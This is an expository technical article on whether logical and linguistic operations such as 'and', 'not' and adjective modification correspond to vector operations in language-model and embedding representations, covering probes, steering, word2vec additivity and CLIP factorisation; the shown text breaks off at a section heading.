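# Conjunction, negation and modification as geometric operations on concept representations

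## Concepts as vectors, and what counts as an operation on them

A language model predicts how a text continues by computing with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as gender, sentiment or the language of a passage, correspond to simple geometric features of these vectors. Speakers combine concepts by joining them with "and" (conjunction), deny them with "not" (negation), or modify them by putting an adjective before a noun (modification). Whether these combinations have counterparts in the geometry is an open question. For example, the same operation might turn a model's vector for "red" into its vector for "not red" and its vector for "tall" into its vector for "not tall", and that operation might be as simple as a sum, a projection or a reflection.

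### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. An activation is the network's vector at one layer and one token position for a given input. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. These vectors usually contain 1,024 to 16,384 numbers, according to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024).

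An activation belongs to one occurrence of a word. In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, Svozil (2026) gives the example of "bank", which enters the network as the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can have different activations in later layers. To define "the vector for red", one must therefore choose a layer, a token position and usually a set of sentences to average over. If a word spans several tokens, one must also choose how to represent them together. Valois and colleagues found that, for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary are single tokens. They represent a word as an ordered sequence of vectors because an average would lose the order of the parts.

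### The geometry in three dimensions

To show the algebra in three dimensions, let h = (2, 1, 3) be an activation and let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the unit vector in the direction of the concept "red".

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For h and u, it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Because u has length one, this number is the coordinate of h along u, which is how far h extends in the "red" direction. It would be negative if h pointed the other way.

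A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few vectors. The multiples of u form a line through the origin, and the weighted sums of u and (0, 0, 1) form a plane. Projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. Projecting h onto the line of u gives 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0.8, −0.6, 3). This remainder is orthogonal, or perpendicular, to u, meaning that their inner product is zero. The orthogonal complement of the line is the set of all vectors orthogonal to it. Reflection reverses the part along u and keeps the remainder, so it sends h to (−0.4, −2.2, 3), whose coordinate along u is −2.

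Now let v = (0, 1, 0) be a direction for "large". The inner product of u and v is 0.8, so they are not orthogonal. An activation with one unit of each concept is u + v = (0.6, 1.8, 0). Its inner product with u is 1.8, although it contains only one unit of "red", because "large" contributes the extra 0.8. Svozil calls this cross-talk, and it disappears when the two directions are orthogonal.

### Concept directions, probes and steering vectors

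A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which the presence or strength of a concept varies. Researchers find and use such directions with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a concept from activations. A steering vector is one that researchers add to activations to push the model's output towards a concept or behaviour. They often compute a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept.

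A computer stores both tools as lists of the same length, which makes them easy to confuse. In the example above, the inner product with u misjudged how red the activation was. The inner product with p = (1.67, 0, 0) measures "red" without cross-talk, because p has inner product 1 with u and 0 with v, but p and u point in different directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call u a representation vector and p a probe vector. They show that accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another.

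The difference matters when someone uses a probe for steering. A clean probe for "large" in the same example is (−1.33, 1, 0). Adding p to an activation to make it redder lowers its reading for "large" by about 2.2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason. Stretching the first axis by a factor of two doubles the first entry of a steering vector, but the first entry of a probe must halve for the readings to stay the same. Converting between the two requires choosing an inner product, as does measuring the angle between two concepts.

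### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent many concepts as directions or linear subspaces. It grew out of regularities in word embeddings, the fixed word vectors of earlier systems, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as transformers that place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception.

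Garg and colleagues write the hypothesis as a sum. The activation for a text is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … , where each aᵢ is the fixed vector of one feature and each zᵢ is the amount of that feature in the text. They prove that features stored this way can still be hard to read with linear probes. When k features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² for linear probes, but roughly with k for the best non-linear methods. A phrase that joins several concepts has more features active, so conjunction increases the number of dimensions a linear probe needs.

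*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the same sum but requires that only a few amounts be nonzero for any text and that none be negative. In a model that met the second requirement, "not red" could not be a negative amount of "red", so it would have to be either the absence of "red" or a separate feature.

Some theoretical work tries to explain why such structure arises. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, count a concept as linearly encoded if changing only that concept always shifts the representation in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour this linear encoding. Lee and colleagues object that such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experimenters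 mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how it is described. The survey describes an experiment on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. The same must hold for claims about operations, since they build on claims of linearity.

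### The question in symbols

Write r(c) for the representation of a concept c, and O for an operation on concepts, such as "not". The question is whether there is a simple map G with

r(O(c)) ≈ G(r(c))

for many concepts c, including concepts that played no part in choosing G. For conjunction the map takes two inputs, and the condition becomes r(A and B) ≈ G(r(A), r(B)).

Mathematicians call a map that preserves operations in this way a homomorphism. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a measurement. One chooses a form for G, such as addition, searches for the component vectors that best reproduce the model's representations, and records the remaining error. He also proved that if G need not be simple and no two inputs have the same analysis into parts, some G always reaches zero error, because G can be a lookup table that returns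 the right vector for each combination. The equation is therefore informative only if one restricts G or tests it on new combinations.

The choice of r can also make the result trivial. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice" and measured how well a learned map predicts the representation of the whole from those of "jump" and "twice". Across different amounts of noise in the training data, their error measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. But they define the representation of the whole as the average of the two parts' representations, so plain averaging would satisfy the equation automatically. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the network itself has a rule for "twice".

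### Five ways to picture a concept

Which maps are available depends on what kind of object a concept is. The table gives the natural candidates for each choice.

| A concept is | "A and B" | "not A" | "a red A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a point (one activation, or an average of several) | sum or average of the two points | constant shift, reflection or learned linear map | add a vector for "red", or multiply by a matrix for "red" |
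| a direction | sum of the two directions | opposite direction, or removal of the component | add some amount of the "red" direction |
| a subspace | intersection of the subspaces | orthogonal complement | projection onto the "red" subspace |
| a half-space (all points that score above a threshold along a direction) | overlap of the half-spaces | the other side of the boundary | overlap with the "red" half-space, or a moved threshold |
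| a soft region (each point belongs to some degree) | the lower of the two degrees, or their product | one minus the degree | reweighted degrees |

The rows give different results for simple cases. The activation h from the worked example lies neither on the "red" line nor in its orthogonal complement, so it is neither "red" nor "not red" on the subspace picture. Every point is one or the other on the half-space picture. A direction has no boundary between "red" and "not red", and reversing a direction gives an opposite, such as "cold" for "hot", which is a stronger claim than "not hot".

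Some authors use representations from more than one row of the table. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from directions for attributes such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", adds a threshold to each to obtain half-spaces, and treats a concept like "bird" as the region where all its half-spaces overlap. Because real activations do not separate cleanly at a threshold, the paper replaces the sharp boundary with a score that rises smoothly from zero to one. The conjunction of two concepts then gets the lower of their two scores on each attribute.

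### Three tests for a candidate map

The fit test measures how well G predicts the representations of combinations that the researcher did not use to choose G. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) does this for phrases in language models. It takes the model's own vectors for the two parts of a phrase and looks for the function whose predictions are closest, on average, to the vector for the whole phrase.

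A good score on the word-analogy task means little without a baseline. In this task, a researcher adds the difference between "debug" and "debugging" to "scream" and checks whether the nearest word is "screaming". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that "screaming" may already be the nearest neighbour of "scream", so the method can succeed even if the differences are not consistent across word pairs. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that these differences are not similar enough to support the arithmetic. Scores also depend on the choice of test items. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

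The law test checks whether G follows the logic of the operation. Negating twice should return the starting point, so G(G(x)) should equal x. Swapping the two halves of an "and" should make no difference, and "red and red" should mean no more than "red". Addition gives the same result in either order, but it fails the repetition law because x + x is twice as long as x. Averaging satisfies both laws. English does not always follow these laws ("not unhappy" is weaker than "happy"), so a map that breaks one may still describe a language model correctly.

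In the intervention test, the researcher applies G to an activation in the middle of a computation and checks whether the output changes as it would if the words had changed. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the two most common edits, on a direction that separates one language from another. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation. Ablation removes the component along d, measured from an average activation μ:

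h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Steering shows whether the direction is enough to change the output, and ablation shows whether the output depends on it. As a control, the experimenters add random vectors of the same length as the steering edit, since any large enough disturbance may change what a model writes.

A map can pass one of these tests and fail others, as a toy network shows. Suppose the network represents every plain statement as (x, y, 0) and its negation as (x, y, 1). Adding (0, 0, 1) then passes the fit test perfectly, even for new statements. Applying it twice gives (x, y, 2) instead of the plain statement, so it fails the law of double negation. Suppose also that the later layers output "true" or "false" based on the sign of x. They do not use the third number, because the network handles "not" at another token position. Adding (0, 0, 1) then leaves the output unchanged, so it fails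 the intervention test. Reversing the sign of x passes the double negation and intervention tests, but it fails the fit test because it gives the wrong vector for every negated statement where x is not zero.

### Structure, computation and control

The toy network also illustrates three claims that are easily confused. Its representations have a structure, which is the shift in the third number. The network computes negation in a different way, and an experimenter can impose negation by reversing the sign of x, an operation the network never uses.

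Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a representation, which a probe can reveal, and using it to produce the output, which takes an intervention to establish. Several experiments from 2026 show how much the two can differ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The study split the activations into many small features and switched off selected groups of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

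*Representation Without Control* (2026) tested financial risk-taking in Gemma and found a direction for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realized or existed only on paper. A linear readout of that status worked on held-out prompts, but steering along the direction did not reliably change the model's choices. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports no case-by-case correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on medical questions (r = −0.002).

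Steering can succeed even if the model does not use the same operation when it reads ordinary text. The added vector can be much longer than anything the model produces by itself, and later layers may respond to it in ways that ordinary text never triggers. To show that a model computes "not" by a given map, a researcher has to identify the layers that apply the map when the model reads the word and the change they make to the activation, then show that blocking this change removes the negation.

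## Why adding two vectors can act like "and"

The simplest candidate for conjunction is vector addition, and the first evidence for it came from word embeddings. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) learned word vectors with skip-gram, a version of word2vec that predicts which words appear near one another. They then added pairs of vectors and looked up the nearest entries in the vocabulary. The nearest entry was "koruna" for "Czech" + "currency" and "Hanoi" for "Vietnam" + "capital". For "Russian" + "river", "Volga River" came second, after "Moscow". Their explanation was that adding vectors multiplies probabilities, so a word scores highly only if both vectors assign it a high probability.

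### The derivation

Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, a word vector v and a context vector u for its role as a neighbour of other words. Let p(c) be the frequency of a word c in the whole text and p(c | A) its frequency near the word A. The ratio p(c | A) / p(c) is the lift that A gives to c. A lift of 4 means c is four times as common near A as in the text overall. The logarithm of the lift is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of A and c.

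In the usual training method, the network learns to tell each real neighbour from k randomly drawn words. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the inner products then approximate PMI, shifted by a constant:

v_A · u_c ≈ log [p(c | A) / p(c)] − log k

Leave the constant aside for now. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers inside them, so

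(v_A + v_B) · u_c ≈ log [ p(c | A) / p(c) × p(c | B) / p(c) ]

The sum therefore scores each context word c by the product of two lifts. For this to mean "and", the product has to match the lift that c receives when A and B are both nearby, which is p(c | A, B) / p(c). By Bayes' rule, this joint lift equals p(A, B | c) / p(A, B). If A and B occur independently of each other near c, the numerator is p(A | c) × p(B | c), and the joint lift equals the product of the two lifts times p(A) p(B) / p(A, B). The last factor does not depend on c, so it does not change the ranking of context words.

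Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the version that needs no independence. The logarithm of the joint lift is exactly

PMI(A, c) + PMI(B, c) + σ(c) − τ

Here σ(c) = log [p(A, B | c) / (p(A | c) p(B | c))] measures how strongly A and B depend on each other near c, and τ = log [p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))] measures how strongly they do so overall. The vector sum captures the first two terms and omits the other two.

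An invented example shows the ranking that results.

| Context word | Lift from "Russian" | Lift from "river" | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2.48 |
| Moscow | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.39 |
| boat | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.10 |
| kitchen | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

"Moscow" ranks first for "Russian" alone and "boat" for "river" alone, but "Volga" ranks first for the sum. This "and" is soft, because a large lift from one word can make up for a small lift from the other. If "Russian" raised "Moscow" 30-fold instead of 8-fold, the product would be 15 and "Moscow" would rank first, as it did in the real vocabulary.

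The derivation so far ranks context words, whereas Mikolov and colleagues looked for a single word whose vector lies near the sum. Allen and Hospedales (2019) connect the two in *Analogies Explained*. They say that "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" have the same distribution as the words found near "man" and "royal" together. The vector for "king" then equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", apart from the dependence terms and an error term for any mismatch between the two distributions.

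### Correcting the vectors

Real embeddings violate the assumption that the inner product equals PMI. Skip-gram has the extra −log k term, so adding two vectors subtracts log k twice. GloVe has separate adjustable constants for each word. A constant error does not change the ranking of contexts, but it moves the sum and can change which word vector is nearest. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) measured these errors and found them too large to ignore.

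Their correction is to subtract the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors from each word vector, and to do the same for the context vectors. They weight by frequency because the lifts between a given context and all words then average exactly 1. If the lifts are all close to 1, the average of their logarithms is nearly zero, and the average of the vectors should be too. Naito and colleagues prove that after this centring the inner product equals PMI up to errors that shrink with the square of the largest PMI. The proof doesn't guarantee small errors for lifts such as 4 or 8, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. On a sample of Wikipedia, the centring brought inner products visibly closer to PMI, and it worked better than subtracting an unweighted average.

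For the main test of "and", they rewrote two-word phrases such as "card game" as single tokens and trained vectors for them along with all other words. They added the vectors for "card" and "game" and counted how many vocabulary entries were at least as close to the sum as the phrase's own vector. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Frequency-weighted centring raised the share of phrases ranked in the top 100 by a factor of 3.5 for GloVe, and the share ranked in the top 10 by a factor of 1.7 for skip-gram. The test used only phrases that people had rated as compositional, so it shows how well addition works when a phrase's meaning comes from its parts.

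The task in a harder test was to find one word from two others, such as "Bangkok" from "Thailand" and "capital". The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. It rose from 0.028 to 0.071 for skip-gram, where plain averaging did equally well, and from 0.067 to 0.078 for GloVe. A method that always ranked the right answer about thirteenth would match even the best of these scores.

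Naito and colleagues also tried the correction on BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They note that a one-layer BERT that attends to a single word reduces to skip-gram, which gives some reason to expect the correction to help. With vectors from the first layer, the score on the two-word test rose from 0.036 to 0.062. They also represented each sentence by the sum of its first-layer word vectors and compared the similarities between sentences with human ratings. The correlation rose on all five datasets, from 0.60 to 0.69 on the most recent. With vectors from the final layer, it rose only from 0.446 to 0.472 on that dataset and fell slightly on the oldest. The correction therefore helped more in the first layer, where BERT is most like a word embedding.

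### Linear recipes for "or" and "not"

"Or" needs a different calculation. Only one word can fill a given position, so the probability of finding A or B there is p(A | c) + p(B | c). Dividing this by the combined overall frequency of the two words gives the lift for "A or B", which is the average of the two lifts, weighted by how common each word is. Averaging the vectors averages the logarithms of the lifts, which gives their geometric mean. For two equally common words with lifts of 8 and 0.5, the correct value is 4.25, but the average vector gives 2. The error is largest for contexts that suit only one of the words, and these are the contexts that "or" should keep. The two methods nearly agree when both lifts are close to 1, because the logarithm is almost a straight line there. For example, lifts of 1.2 and 0.9 give 1.05 and 1.04.

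Naito and colleagues represent "or" with this frequency-weighted average of vectors. To test it, they picked 500 random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with an invented word such as "apple_OR_banana" in a second copy of the text, and trained on both copies. The predicted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the learned vector in skip-gram and 0.91 in GloVe, and the invented word was almost always the nearest of two million candidates. The predictions were much less accurate for real words. For 985 nouns that cover several narrower nouns, the similarity in skip-gram averaged 0.39, against 0.20 for a randomly chosen noun. For "computer or phone", the expected word "electronics" came seventh, behind words such as "computers" and "software".

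For two equally common words, the recipe for "and" gives v_A + v_B and the recipe for "or" gives half of that. The two vectors point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine similarity to any other vector. A high cosine score for a sum is therefore evidence that the vector combines the two words, but it doesn't show whether the combination is "and" or "or".

"Not" requires a choice of category. Naito and colleagues note that the opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" in the relation of parent and child. Given a set of words S, they define "not w" as all the other members of S. They measure vectors from the frequency-weighted average of S, and if w makes up a share q of the occurrences of S, their formula is

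not w ≈ −[q / (1 − q)] × w

If "love" and "hate" make up the whole set and are equally common, reflecting "love" through their midpoint gives "not love", which is "hate". Applying the formula twice returns the original vector if the second step uses 1 − q as the share.

The formula follows almost entirely from the recipe for "or". In any set of points, the average of all members but one lies on the far side of the centre from the one left out. There is little evidence on whether the vector for a real antonym also lies there. The paper plots the numbers from −9 to 9 in two dimensions, and 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the centre of the positive numbers. When the set includes negative numbers, 1 and 9 fall on the same side of the centre and the negative numbers on the other. The user also has to choose the category, so the recipe does not give a single map that takes both "red" to "not red"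 and "tall" to "not tall".

### Where the sum stops meaning "and"

#### Dependent words

The derivation assumes that A and B occur independently near each context word, which is seldom true. For example, "Air" and "Canada" appear together near "flight" far more often than independence would predict, because they name an airline. Mikolov and colleagues used "Air Canada" as an example of a phrase whose meaning is hard to get by combining the vectors for its words, and they treated each such phrase as a single token.

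Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the errors in Allen and Hospedales's theory. In that theory, an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" holds because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen". In a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the word pairs needed for a standard set of analogies ever occurred within the same five-word window. Where the counts existed, the dependence errors were several times as large as the paraphrase error for most types of analogy. Missing counts may explain part of their size, because the calculation replaces them with a large negative number. The paraphrase error was also sizable. Of the 100 million possible pairs of common words, at least several hundred thousand were, on average, better paraphrases than the correct one.

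Skip-gram vectors trained on the same text solved analogies about as well as usual. Small error terms therefore cannot explain why vector arithmetic works on analogies, and they are a doubtful explanation for sums such as "Czech" + "currency". A search for the nearest word can succeed despite large errors, because the right word only has to be closer than any other word.

Some words, such as "not" and perhaps some adjectives, change the meaning of another word rather than adding their own. Lebret and Collobert (2015), in *The Sum of Its Parts*, trained word vectors so that their average would represent a phrase. They restricted the method to noun and verb phrases such as "the red cat", because they expected a weighted sum to fail where a word acts as an operator in this way.

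#### Frequency and length

The original skip-gram predicts the probabilities p(c | A) without dividing by p(c), so adding vectors counts the overall frequency of c twice. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and has a lift of 1 from both "Russian" and "river", while "Volga" makes up 0.01% and has lifts of 4 and 3. Near both words, "the" should be about 42 times as common as "Volga". Multiplying the raw probabilities instead makes it more than 20,000 times as common. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, derive the correct rule for m words, which multiplies the m probabilities and divides by p(c) to the power m − 1. They prove that this rule reduces to plain addition if all words are equally common, which is far from true of any language.

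The longer of two vectors has more influence on their sum. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) show in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that rarer words have longer vectors in an idealised skip-gram model. The sum of "the" and "apple" should therefore lie closer to "apple". This is often useful, since rare words tend to carry more information, but in logical "and" both sides count equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test the prediction directly, because a sum of two vectors is not a word and has no counts.

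#### Repetition

"A and A" means A, but v_A + v_A squares every lift, so a context that A makes 4 times as likely becomes 16 times as likely. Because a word is completely dependent on itself, the term σ(c) − τ in the exact identity equals −PMI(A, c) and cancels the second copy, but the sum omits this term. Near-synonyms produce a smaller error of the same kind. "River" and "stream" favour many of the same contexts for the same reason, and their sum counts that reason twice.

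Averaging fixes the problem for exact repetition, but it weakens genuine conjunctions. For "Volga", the average of "Russian" and "river" gives a lift of √12, or about 3.5, less than the 4 from "Russian" alone. The sum is right when two words provide independent evidence and the average is right when they provide the same evidence, so a fixed rule for combining vectors cannot fit both cases unless the vectors themselves encode how much the words overlap.

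### From word vectors to a transformer's output

A transformer scores output tokens by inner products, as skip-gram does. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) gives the probability of a token with output vector w as proportional to exp(h · w), where h is the final activation. If h is the sum of two parts, each part multiplies the odds between any two tokens by its own factor. A token that scores high on both parts can therefore be the most probable, even if it would not rank first on either part alone.

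*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports a mechanism of this kind in how language models recall facts. Several components each contribute to the output, and the sum gives the correct answer although no single contribution is enough. For a question about which country the Colosseum is in, for example, one contribution might raise the scores of countries and another the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, so "Italy" would be raised by both. The analysis used a small dataset, but it examined addition that the model itself performs, whereas in the word-embedding experiments the researchers add the vectors.

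The rest of the derivation applies less well to transformers. Their scores correspond to probabilities, not lifts, so adding the final activations from two texts counts common tokens twice, as in the original skip-gram. Subtracting an activation that produces the overall token frequencies would correct this, for the same reason that centring helps word vectors. Most transformers also rescale the final activation to a standard length before computing the scores. Doubling an activation before that step changes nothing, so repetition does no harm there, but the rescaling also removes the difference between a sum and an average.

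The output layer limits how well a model can express "or". *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the vectors have too few dimensions, inner-product scores cannot reproduce the true next-word probabilities for every text. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as a simple case. If the output vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man exactly, then for every activation the probabilities of "king" and "woman" have the same product as those of "queen" and "man". A model that predicts "king" and "woman" with equal probability can therefore give each at most 25%, because "queen" and "man" together must get at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together.

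The link between inner products and word probabilities also holds only at the last layer. Activations in the middle layers feed into further non-linear computation, so the derivation gives no reason to expect a product of probabilities there. The derivation also doesn't imply that the activation for a text containing "A and B" is the sum of the activations for A and for B, since the network computes all three separately and its training rewards only correct predictions.

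## When concepts combine by addition: separate components and orthogonality

Even without such a guarantee, a network's vectors for combinations such as "red square" may be additive. To find out, researchers collect the vectors for many combinations and look for one component per concept such that each vector is the sum of its concepts' components.

### A mean plus one component for each concept

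Suppose every input has a colour and a shape. The vectors have a linear factorisation if each is the sum of a shared mean, a component that depends only on the colour, and a component that depends only on the shape:

r(red, square) = m + a_red + b_square

Equivalently, changing red to blue shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the shape. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove that the components are unique if the colour components sum to zero and the shape components do too. They also prove that simple averages give the smallest total squared error. For example, the red component is the average of all red vectors minus the average of all vectors.

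An invented example has two colours and two shapes. The average of its four vectors is (4, 4) and the average of the two red ones is (6, 4), so a_red = (2, 0) and a_blue = (−2, 0). Similarly, b_square = (1, 2) and b_circle = (−1, −2).

| Combination | Vector | Sum of components | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | (7, 7) | (7, 6) | (0, 1) |
| red circle | (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (0, −1) |
| blue square | (3, 5) | (3, 6) | (0, −1) |
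| blue circle | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

The share of variance that the components explain, R², is one minus the squared errors divided by the squared distances from the mean. Here it is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. The remaining tenth depends on which colour goes with which shape, and no sum of separate components can reproduce it.

R² should be compared with a random baseline, because the components are fitted to the vectors. Four random vectors in a two-by-two grid would score 0.67 on average, and a hundred in a ten-by-ten grid would score 0.18. A high R² also doesn't imply that the components are orthogonal. In the example, the red and square components have an inner product of 2.

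### Components of captions in CLIP

Trager and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space and gives matching pairs a high inner product. They proved that CLIP's caption vectors factorise exactly if, under the model's probabilities, the concepts are independent given any image. This is close to the independence assumption that makes a sum of word vectors act like "and". A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most probable colour for an image is the same whichever shape one assumes, and the most probable shape is the same whichever colour one assumes, the sums of components give the same classification as the original caption vectors.

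They tested this on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with attribute-object pairs. The usual method compares each image with 28,175 captions, one for each pair, whereas the component method needs only 360 vectors. The components identified the correct pair for 11.5% of images and the full captions for 7.7%. On a set of shoe photographs, the full captions did better (12.4% against 10.8%). Captions that named only the attribute or only the object did worse than the components on both sets (10.0% and 8.4%), so the component for "red" differs usefully from the vector for a caption about "red" alone. These scores are weak evidence about R², because accuracy was low throughout and a classifier can choose correctly despite large errors in the vectors.

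A retrieval experiment tested more directly whether a shift stays the same in new contexts. Trager and colleagues searched for a photograph of a particular garment using a description such as a person wearing it on a couch. For a shirt, they took the vector for the description with a generic shirt, subtracted the average image vector for shirts and added the average for the particular shirt. This method scored 37.0, where 100 would mean that the right image always came first. A method that learned a new word for each garment scored 28.4. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1, so the result depended on using the difference between the two averages.

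The sum can also discard meaning that belongs to a combination. In one experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the word "house" in the prompt "a photo of a green house" altered the meaning of "green". When the generator was instead given the sum of the components for "green" and "house", computed from five colours and four objects, it drew houses that were green in colour. Someone editing images may want this result, but a model that processes text has to keep the special meaning of such a phrase.

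### What generalising to new combinations requires

The CLIP results leave open why a network would learn separate components at all. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that it must if it is to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from the training data. In their setting, an encoder turns each image into a vector, and one linear classifier per concept reads the value of that concept. They train the classifiers on some combinations of values and make three demands:

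- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the space gets the right label from every classifier.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

Their theorem covers k concepts with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard measure of classification error. The permitted subsets are either all those with just over half the combinations (2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1), or all those with one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. The three demands hold if and only if the vectors factorise and the shift between the two values of each concept is orthogonal to the shift for every other concept.

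With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. The sums of components in the table factorise perfectly, so they show what goes wrong when only orthogonality is missing. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the blue square is missing, the closest red and blue points are the two circles, at (5, 2) and (1, 2). The boundary is then the line where the first coordinate equals 3, which passes through the blue square at (3, 6). If the red circle is missing instead, the boundary moves to 5 and passes through the red circle. The two classifiers disagree about every point between these lines. If the square component were (0, 2), the four points would form a rectangle and both boundaries would be at 4.

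In the general proof, stability forces every training point to the edge of the gap, so changing the shape cannot change the colour reading. The widest gap also makes the colour classifier's weights parallel to the colour shift. Because a shape shift leaves the colour reading unchanged, it must be orthogonal to the colour shift.

The word "requires" in the title depends on these training assumptions. A linear readout can avoid cross-talk even when the components are not orthogonal, as the probe with weights (2, −1) does in the example. The theorem shows that gradient descent will not find such a readout from every permitted subset. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also note that the theory keeps the encoder fixed while the classifiers change, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once on a single dataset.

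### Dimensions and measurements

Linear classifiers that identify every combination of k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, the 1,728 combinations of three concepts with 12 values each can fit in three dimensions if each concept has its own axis with its values in order along it. If the classifiers must also give one fixed score to the right value and another to every wrong value, they need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for n values per concept, or 34 in this example. When Uselis and colleagues trained small networks, the number of dimensions needed ranged from close to k to about 2k, depending on the loss.

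They then measured how closely existing encoders fit the predicted form. They tested CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions, on image sets in which a few concepts vary systematically. In one set, these concepts are shape, size, colour, orientation and two position coordinates. Before computing R², they kept only the part of each vector that linear probes use and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. R² was 0.4–0.6, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. The sum therefore left much of the variation unexplained.

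The components were closer to orthogonal than in an untrained network. The average similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09–0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. Directions for the same concept had a similarity of 0.53–0.55. Most concepts with ordered values, such as size, needed four dimensions or fewer.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders with a higher R² did better on the new combinations, and this correlation held across three datasets and many training-set sizes. It supports a link between factorisation and generalisation, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, because better training could improve both.

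### From vision encoders to language models

A language model also ends in a linear readout trained with a similar loss, and it must handle combinations that its training text did not contain. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for orthogonal components in its final activations. Like the probability argument for sums, the theorem applies less well to earlier layers. It also assumes that every input has a value for every concept, whereas most sentences don't involve most concepts. A language model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, so the minimum of k dimensions does not limit the total number of concepts it can represent.

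More basically, a plain sum does not record which property belongs to which object. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same four concepts, so their components have the same sum. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how properties attach to objects. A language model has to distinguish the two phrases, so it must have either components for facts such as "the first object is red" or terms that depend on which property is paired with which object.

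### Replacing one component by projection

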